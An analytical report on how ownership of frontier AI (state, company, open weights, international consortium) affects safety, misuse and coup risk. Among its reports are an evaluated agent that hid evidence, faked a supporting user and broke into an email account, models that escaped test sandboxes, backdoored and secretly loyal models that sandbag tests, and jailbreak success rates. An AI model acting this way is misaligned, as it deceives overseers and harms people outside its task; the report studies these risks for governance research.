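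Some readers thought the authors had undervalued delay. They argued that centralisation might greatly slow progress, which would help if alignment needs more time. They cited nuclear fusion, where they said public money went to one large reactor design for decades and left too little for the alternatives. Others blamed fusion's slow progress on materials and computers that didn't yet exist. The authors called delay a reasonable argument for centralising, though they preferred targeted safety work to general inefficiency. They also agreed that stopping one project could be much easier than stopping many.

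Davidson later became more worried about racing. A commenter had noted that companies released models that blatantly lied and that customers, including the commenter, used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumers, but it changed his view only slightly because he didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better. He now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

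The AI Futures Project proposes a verified slowdown that would apply to several projects at once. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes companies in several countries scaling up slowly and being open about everything except the weights. This would keep some of the protection against concentrated power without letting each company decide its own speed, but it requires an agreement with China, which Davidson and Hadshar mostly assume does not exist.

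### Evidence from prisons, power plants and reactors

Older industries offer evidence about how public and private owners treat safety. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a contractor. It builds on Grossman and Hart's idea that the owner holds every right the contract does not assign.

In the model, one manager runs a prison and puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The cost cuts save *c*(*e*) but lower quality by *b*(*e*), for example when the manager hires cheaper guards. The improvements are worth *β*(*i*), net of their cost. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or require the improvements.

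A contractor can make a cost cut without permission and keep all the savings, but must bargain with the government to get paid for an improvement, and receives half its value. A public employee needs approval for both. The government can also replace the employee and still use part of the idea, so the employee bargains only over the remaining share, *λ*, and receives half of that. Each manager works until the last unit of effort just repays itself:

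- Best for society: *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1
- Contractor: *c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*β*′(*i*) = 1
- Public employee: ½*λ*[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 and ½*λβ*′(*i*) = 1

The contractor ignores the lost quality, *b*, when deciding how much to cut costs, and so cuts too much. The employee does too little of everything. Private provision is therefore generally cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

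Suppose a contractor runs an AI laboratory for a government and can save $10 million by dropping a human review of the model's work. If the review is worth $8 million, society gains $2 million from the cut and the contractor gains $10 million. With *λ* at one half, an employee with the same idea would gain $500,000. If the review is worth $500 million because it might prevent a disaster, the contractor would still gain $10 million from the cut. A government that owned the laboratory and understood the risk would refuse to make the cut.

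Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, though they say the opposite case would be easy to analyse. Catastrophic risk is an example of that opposite case, which makes the argument for public ownership stronger for AI than for prisons. However, their basic model also assumes an official who perfectly represents society, and an official desperate to beat China might approve a harmful cut. The model also fits a contractor with a government client better than a company selling chatbots to the public, because no chatbot customer would pay half the value of preventing a catastrophe.

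Hart and colleagues keep ownership separate from competition, since state firms can compete and a private firm can be a monopoly. They assume that public managers have weak incentives because they are easy to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes this, attributing the weak incentives to governments' greater readiness to cover public managers' losses. A well-funded AI project would then have little financial reason to skip safety work, though it could still be short of time.

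Public owners have a poor record of obeying safety rules set by others. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American environmental laws. The samples covered over 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and over 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The table combines results from a summary on an LSE website and from Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015).

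| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Committing high-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more likely |
| Receiving a fine after breaking clean-air rules | 20% less likely |
| Facing formal enforcement after breaking water rules | 3% less likely |

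Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A public manager must win political support for the money that compliance requires, while a firm can often pass the cost to customers. Public bodies are also harder to punish, because a fine falls on taxpayers and closure is seldom realistic. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy, for example. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, won an exemption from Congress after courts and officials blocked it from building a dam that conflicted with environmental law.

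The explanation about money may not apply to a national AI project, which would probably have a generous budget. The explanation about punishment does apply, because a project that politicians considered vital to national survival would have stronger allies than any water utility. The comparison is limited, though, because public utilities may serve places that private firms avoid, and ordinary pollution violations are very different from a rare catastrophe. Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability.

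Nuclear power is closer to AI in the scale of a possible accident. Catherine Hausman's 2014 study, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, covers the period when American utilities with regulated prices sold about half the country's reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to make money. Hausman compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at unsold ones, and found that safety improved after the sales while the reactors generated more electricity.

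This is evidence against the idea that a stronger profit motive always makes dangerous technology less safe. It is an imperfect comparison of state and company, because many of the sellers were private companies whose prices the state controlled. A reactor also earns nothing while it is shut for repairs, so its owner profits from preventing small faults. The same federal regulator could close any of the reactors, and engineers understood how they worked. AI companies have no such regulator and, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, don't understand how their AIs work.

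### Who would have reported the 2026 incidents

Several cases in which AI models entered real outside systems became public in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four of them between July and September, all from cybersecurity tests. Any owner could make the configuration mistake behind these four. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that the mistake had connected the models to the internet when they had been told they were in a simulation.

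Field describes another case, which Christiano used in his lectures. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude agent published malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its assignment. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request, and broke into a maintainer's email.

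Much of the detail about the OpenAI case described earlier came from the victim, Hugging Face. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, reports that the company reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the intruding agent. OpenAI had loosened some of the models' usual restrictions to measure their hacking ability.

Outsiders therefore learned about these cases from the developer, an independent tester or the victim. A classified project would probably not tell the public about an incident, and it might never admit a foreign government's testers. Victims could still notice an intrusion, but they might blame criminals or foreign spies, and officials could ask them to keep quiet. A classified laboratory might also have fewer incidents if it kept its computers off the internet more reliably than the companies did.

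An absence of reported incidents would reveal very little about whether a classified project is safe. Suppose an unsafe company has an 80 per cent chance of a public incident in a given year and a safe one has a 20 per cent chance. Someone who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should lower the probability that it is unsafe to 20 per cent after a year with no reported incidents. If secrecy cuts the chance of a public report to 10 per cent for an unsafe company and 2 per cent for a safe one, a year without reports should lower that probability only to 48 per cent.

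## How the owner changes the risk of misuse

Most accounts of AI misuse describe a customer who asks an AI company's model for help with an attack and succeeds or fails depending on how good the company's safeguards are. This description fits only if the company has the only copy of the weights, the attacker has to go through the company to use the model, and the company isn't planning the harm itself. If the weights are open, attackers can get their own copy and use the model without going through the company. If a state owns the model, the state itself may be planning the harm.

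### What a company can do about a dangerous customer

A company with custody of its model's weights can train the model to refuse harmful requests and use separate software to screen requests. It can also ban users, fix safeguards that users bypass, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, screening and bans all require control over access. Once a developer publishes the weights, the only safeguards left are those inside the model, such as refusal training, and people with the weights can often remove these easily.

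Monitoring can deter attackers as well as block them. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering whether to use an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, the officer may as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. Over 100 attempts, the officer has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the operation, the officer has only about a one in six chance of succeeding before being exposed.

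A company can also give different customers different versions of a model. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model, limiting the strongest hacking abilities at first to trusted testers.

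This arrangement gives a hospital's security contractor a better tool than an extortionist can get, but it leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender. An elected government would have a better claim to make that decision, though its own intelligence agencies would also be applying for access. A developer that releases its models openly can't reserve the better tool for defenders, because anyone who downloads the general version can try to remove its safeguards.

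### When the owner is the abuser

If a government owned the model and kept it secret, criminals couldn't use it unless they stole the weights. But the government could use the model to read its citizens' messages, identify anonymous critics or break into other countries' networks. The officials who set the model's safeguards would regard these uses as policy rather than misuse.

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, worries that AI systems staffing a tax agency would obey an order to pursue a government's political opponents, whereas human officials might leak the order, report it or resign. He adds that existing laws don't anticipate how well AI can unmask anonymous people or watch whole populations, and that legislatures and courts have been much slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch.

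Barak thinks that training the model to refuse such orders would fail as a defence. A model in a classified facility has little information beyond its task, so it may not be able to distinguish an abuse from a legitimate investigation. Its users also want a predictable tool, and he expects strong pressure to supply them with models that refuse less. He would rather give oversight bodies, journalists and citizens their own powerful AI. An AI monitor could read far more classified material than a human inspector, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on the government giving the monitor access, which a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

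Companies can misuse their own AI too. *The Closing Window* mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But a company can't arrest anyone, and it is subject to courts and regulators. A company separate from the government can also refuse to let it use a model for some purposes, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the state owned the model, there would be no supplier to object.

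A government can carry out repression without owning the best model. A security service can probably sort through millions of messages with a model it has bought or downloaded. Nationalizing the leading companies would therefore change the risk most for abuses that need the most advanced AI, such as breaking into well-defended networks.

### When nobody can refuse service

People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. But the developers can't cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal, and the safeguards inside current open-weight models are weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques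 defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result agrees with what AISI found in other open models.

For now, the main protection is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability in July 2026, and Barry measured it in October for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index of capabilities.

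| Measurement | Open models | Ability | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Open models in general | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | 177 days |

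Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because time had passed. Closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best private ones than the table shows.

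AISI's figure for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by July. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had nobody defending it, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. The open models also cost less, at an estimated $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 for the closed model.

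A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived without comparable safeguards. Z.ai also gave defenders some warning. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

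How much this helps depends on how fast an organisation installs fixes. Suppose open models are six months behind and defenders need two months to find a flaw and write a fix. A cloud company that installs the fix within a month has three months to spare. A hospital that takes nine months to install it is exposed for five months. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

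Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks that compromised six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that let an intruder read people's files as soon as they loaded a web page.

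That October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people called it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) whether he had misjudged the danger. He thought the strain on security teams seemed to be a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing the internet. The number of disclosures can't show whether he was right, because it would rise whether defenders were clearing a backlog or attackers were finding more ways in.

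A secret government project might be years ahead of any open model, but ordinary defenders would benefit only if the government let them use its model. A ban on open weights in one country would do little to extend that lead while the best open models come from another country. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

### When a release can't be undone

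In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI envisions restraining AI through a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing, with all large clusters of AI chips moved into monitored data centres. This approach depends on governments being able to police training much more easily than use, since training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few.

Barnett is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include those that could cause a catastrophe directly, greatly help someone build such a model, or be modified to do either. Deleting such a model after training wouldn't solve the problem, because hidden copies are as hard to rule out as they are after a theft. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate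 versions. *The Closing Window* therefore rates both creating and releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

The spread of hardware is difficult but not impossible to reverse. If smugglers or uncooperative states hold enough chips in places that nobody tracks, inspectors can't be sure that a ban on training is working. Better training methods make this worse by reducing the computing needed for a given ability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 after four years at the slower rate, or about 28 after two years at the faster rate. A government that monitored every large data centre could then still miss the training run, even if no company had ever released a model's weights.

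A government owner could reduce the risk that a model's weights are published, because it would have no commercial reason to publish them. But it might keep chips in military data centres closed to foreign inspectors, or stockpile them before a ban took effect. Rival states would then find it harder to check that training had stopped than if private companies held the chips.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early, for instance by tracking chips and offering small buyers remote access instead of selling them hardware. He doesn't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous, and his plan would let people keep using them. So although the release of GLM-5.3 is a serious problem for hospitals, by his own definition it hasn't made it too late to act.

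### Who finds a weakness in the internet's encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Intelligence agencies would want this knowledge. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks.

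The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. Hale (2026) reported in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that officials acknowledged AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

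The secrecy caused confusion. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings broke or only weakened them. Rumours spread that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the NSA's advice to papers Anthropic had published on a different kind of cryptography, but the companies later said the papers were unrelated.

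Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed such work because the world was already changing its encryption, and public attacks would show which new methods could be trusted. His argument is weaker for flaws in systems that people still rely on.

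Both companies had good reasons to warn people. They use encryption to protect their customers' data and their own weights, and neither company's business depends on reading other people's messages, which is part of an intelligence agency's work. The NSA has warned that adversaries already collect encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). An agency that secretly learned to decrypt such a collection would have a strong reason not to tell anyone to change their encryption.

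An agency deciding whether to keep a weakness secret would also have to consider whether a rival might find it. Suppose a year of secret access brings the agency 10 units of benefit, and a rival's use of the weakness would do 100 units of harm to the agency's country. Silence is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival finding the weakness that year is below 10 per cent. Two companies have separately found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests the chance is higher than that, although they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. An agency might still stay silent if it was confident that its AI was far ahead of its rivals'. Although the companies' AI is privately owned, the US government now knows about the weaknesses they found and could exploit them against anyone slow to change.

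An open project could have reported the weaknesses just as discreetly. But if it had already released the model that found them, anyone could have asked that model to look for the same weaknesses, and the project couldn't have added safeguards to the copies. Keeping the model closed has only postponed this problem. Otto reports that US federal agencies have until 2030 to complete the change. If open models stay less than a year behind closed ones, they could make similar discoveries well before then.

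### Control against distribution

Barak describes a conflict between control and distribution. Tighter control, such as limiting the best models to governments or trusted organisations, guards against misuse by outsiders but can increase the risk that a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. Wider distribution guards against that domination but can make misuse by outsiders more likely.

His preferred balance varies with the kind of attack. In cybersecurity he favours distribution at least as much as control, because he expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. AI makes repairs cheaper and could give a small charity or town hall the equivalent of a round-the-clock security staff. He accepts that attackers may adopt new tools sooner, and the Firefox experiment is evidence that this early period could be damaging.

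Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, and defenders can screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and prepare vaccines quickly. But these defences take time to build, so he would restrict what models will answer in the meantime. He doesn't expect the restrictions to last, because open models are steadily improving.

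Some people would reserve the most powerful models for national security and for research inside AI companies. Barak replies that these are the riskiest uses, and that a model reliable enough for them should be reliable enough to offer to the public with good safeguards. His argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse. A closed project may well overlook a fault that millions of users would notice, but it can vet its small staff, whereas a few of a billion users will be looking for help with a massacre. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, although he writes in a personal capacity.

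The case for tight control depends on who would exercise it. If courts and a free press can restrain the owner, limiting access mainly keeps dangerous tools from criminals. If the owner is a government that spies on its opponents, the same limits leave the most likely abuser with the best model and deny its victims tools they could use to protect themselves.

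## Who could use AI to seize power, and who could stop them

An owner with a very capable AI could go beyond spying on opponents and take over the country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group might do this, even in an established democracy. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes power. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the courts, the legislature and other checks until nobody can overrule him. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies.

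Coup plotters have always needed other people's help. Davidson explained why in an August 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a military coup succeeds once they all expect it to. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to refuse, so a plot seldom gets started. An executive coup also needs helpers, such as officials willing to prosecute opponents. AI could replace both the soldiers and the officials.

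### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to obey one person or a small group. They may do this without planning a coup. In one hypothetical example, a head of state argues during a tense rivalry that military robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without deciding which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the president, since the Constitution's drafters didn't plan for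 a robot army.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could order obedient AI researchers to plant such a loyalty in the company's next model. That model would pass the loyalty on when it helped build its successor, and its descendants would eventually design weapons for the army. Davidson told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that this is technically more plausible than an AI developing hidden aims by accident, because someone would be working hard to install and hide the loyalty. Researchers at Anthropic had already trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. In April 2025, Davidson thought that enough testing would probably expose any such agenda in the models of that time.

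Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Davidson gives the example of a leader who diverts 1 per cent of a project's computing power and gets the equivalent of a million brilliant people plotting full time. Access could narrow because fewer organisations can afford to compete, or because AI replaces the employees who now use the best models in their work.

Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access each make the others easier to achieve. Openly loyal AI researchers can plant a secret loyalty, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI can hide that loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities, or give its leader's opponents bad advice.

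Davidson and colleagues say their analysis doesn't depend on strong assumptions about how many AI projects there are or whether alignment succeeds. They think a single project would make a coup significantly more likely, but they still see a serious risk with several equally capable companies. Misalignment would deter a leader only if it were obvious. If no one noticed it, his coup might work until the AI took power from him, and if alignment succeeded, he could align the AI to himself.

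Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, saw some hope that fear of misalignment might deter a chief executive from making an AI secretly loyal to him. An AI that had learned to hide its loyalty might be hiding other aims from him too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could keep back more sophisticated tests that the AI had never learned to pass. But he accepted that a company worried about misalignment might hesitate to push its AI into the armed forces, a step that a coup might require.

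### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all three risk factors in an invented story about a government project:

1. In 2030 the US government puts the most advanced AI development, and the computers for it, under a single authority called Project Prometheus. It appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead the project and gives him very broad powers.
2. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
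3. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
4. His AI workforce builds in the loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next. No outside organisation can detect it, because the project is so far ahead.
5. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly answer to Reeves.
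6. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The government, not Reeves, owns the project throughout and appears to control it until the last step.

If a company ran the project instead and nothing else changed, the story would fail at the first step, because a company can't order its competitors to hand over their work. Those competitors would have the skill to examine its models, and the armed forces could buy from several suppliers. The story would work again if the company automated its research first and left everyone else far behind. The story therefore depends on the project having no close competitor, which a government can arrange by decree but a company would have to achieve by outpacing the others. A rival company would make Reeves's plan harder even if the government still owned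 Prometheus.

### Presidents, generals and chief executives

The table sets out the routes that best suit each kind of plotter.

| Plotter | Likely route | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Openly loyal AI in the army and the civil service | Can claim a right to be obeyed | Everyone can see it happening |
| General | Hacking or misleading the AI that other officers rely on | Access to restricted tools, and some troops | Officers who use a different system |
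| Company head | Secret loyalty, or a private robot force | Has the best AI by default | Has to keep the plan secret |

In one of the Forethought scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system. A few officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into that system. It then tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This creates the expectation that Singh describes, and the plotters don't need to capture a radio station to do it.

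In another scenario, a company automates its own workforce, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make a swarm of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leading officials. The government does what people would hope, but only after the company has become stronger than the government.

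Davidson told AXRP that a president has less to fear from exposure than a chief executive does, because a president can present each step as legitimate. A company that planted a secret loyalty in its AI would have to worry that someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later and find the loyalty. The AI would also have to pass the loyalty on to hundreds of specialised military systems while the army's own experts reviewed the designs.

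He couldn't recall an arms manufacturer using its own weapons to stage a coup. A manufacturer needs soldiers to operate the weapons, and it competes with other suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could design the weapons for every supplier.

### How likely Davidson thinks a coup is

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, though he called the figure "very made up". His estimate for an AI takeover was roughly the same. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want to use it to gain influence. He was less sure that someone would do something as extreme as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work. If each of these last two steps has a 40 per cent chance,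 the chance of both is 16 per cent, and the earlier steps lower the total a little further.

He wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because a president and a company could each use AI to seize power by a separate route. If the two routes were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 19 per cent.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson again guessed a 10 per cent risk for the United States, this time over 30 years. He thought existing political trends alone would produce a risk of about 2 per cent, so AI accounts for about four fifths of his estimate. He didn't give a number for the next five years but thought there was a risk even then if AI automated AI research.

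These are one researcher's guesses, and past coups provide little evidence for or against them because the plotters needed soldiers. Davidson's view that AI multiplies the risk about fivefold depends almost entirely on how far AI can replace soldiers.

### A government that can step in

If a company started to become dangerously powerful, its government might stop it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar rely on this in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) when they consider whether the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world. That would require AI to improve itself so quickly that the project could overpower every country before anyone stopped it.

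They think a private company is less likely to get that far than one government or a group of governments. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it once the danger is clear. No one has the same power over a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless prefer the first project to be led by governments, in case it ends up ruling the world. Corporate boards were not designed or tested for exercising political power. If the AI obeys the chief executive, the result is probably a dictatorship. If it obeys the company's governance rules, the chief executive might outwit the board, and if not, the largest shareholders would rule. They also expect a government to step in eventually, which would put the project under state control in a hurry and without allies.

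Their preference is consistent with their claim about companies, because how likely an owner is to gain world power is a separate question from what happens afterwards. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a world government and a group of democracies has a 15 per cent chance. If the company's rule would become a dictatorship 80 per cent of the time and the group's 20 per cent, the overall risk of dictatorship is 4 per cent with the company and 3 per cent with the group. These numbers are invented, and a modest change would reverse the result. MacAskill and Hadshar describe their conclusions as weakly held and leave many other considerations aside.

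They want several democracies to share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary and would fix each country's voting weight in advance. Otherwise a country could gain votes after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones.

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would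 stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

An American president who wanted to seize power would already control the project's everyday decisions, and half of its data centres would be on American soil. As a defence, MacAskill proposes giving every founder access to kill switches for the data centres and splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. A model has to be decrypted to run on ordinary hardware, so splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a running one.

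MacAskill tentatively favours this plan, but he lists the concentration and abuse of power among its disadvantages compared with well-regulated private development.

### Shares for the world, rules from the state

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate these companies and could stop them from deploying or even developing a dangerous model. It would also promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

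Bostrom says today's industry already roughly resembles this model, so accepting the model would mainly mean resisting nationalisation. He expects it to be quicker to set up than a new international body because it uses existing company law. If China's government and business leaders owned part of an American AGI company, they would have some reason not to sabotage it. He doesn't expect shared ownership to be enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects.

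To make seizure difficult, the company could place data centres and intellectual property abroad, and governments could write investors' rights into treaties. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signals. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send signals, the data centres would shut down once six of them stopped.

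MacAskill and Hadshar see the state's ability to seize a company as a reason to worry less about private AGI, but Bostrom wants to make seizure as difficult and costly as possible. He would leave the state the power to regulate, and he argues that a project could then proceed only if both the company and the host government were in favour. A nationalised project would need only the government's approval.

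### Checking the inequality figures

Bostrom also argues that worldwide share ownership would distribute influence less unequally than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

In his government case, all Americans have equal influence and nobody else has any. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's people. Line everyone up from the least influential to the most, and plot the share of all influence held by the people up to each point. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle, ½ × 0.042 × 1, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice that area:

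1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

This confirms Bostrom's figure of about 0.96. More generally, if a fraction *p* of the world shares everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − *p*.

Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient for world stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from 0.89 for wealth in general and adjusts upward because the rich own an even larger share of financial assets. Stock ownership is therefore about as unequal as if 8 to 10 per cent of the world's people held equal shares and everyone else held none. On his measure, worldwide shareholding is like roughly doubling the number of people with a say.

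The comparison leaves out who makes the decisions. Americans don't direct a secret government laboratory by equal vote, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project as vice president. Shareholders don't have equal votes either. One of Bostrom's illustrations has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the most powerful class could go to founders and other key parties.

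Suppose 90 per cent of the shares carry one vote each, 9 per cent carry ten and 1 per cent, held by the founders, carry a thousand. Every hundred shares then carry 1,180 votes, of which the founders have 1,000, or about 85 per cent. The table assumes that there are a handful of founders and that a tenth of the world's people share the remaining votes equally.

| Who has influence | Gini coefficient |
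|---|---|
| World shareholders, with one vote per share | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| All Americans equally, and nobody else | 0.96 |
| World shareholders, with most votes held by the founders | 0.98 |
| One president or one chief executive | Almost 1 |

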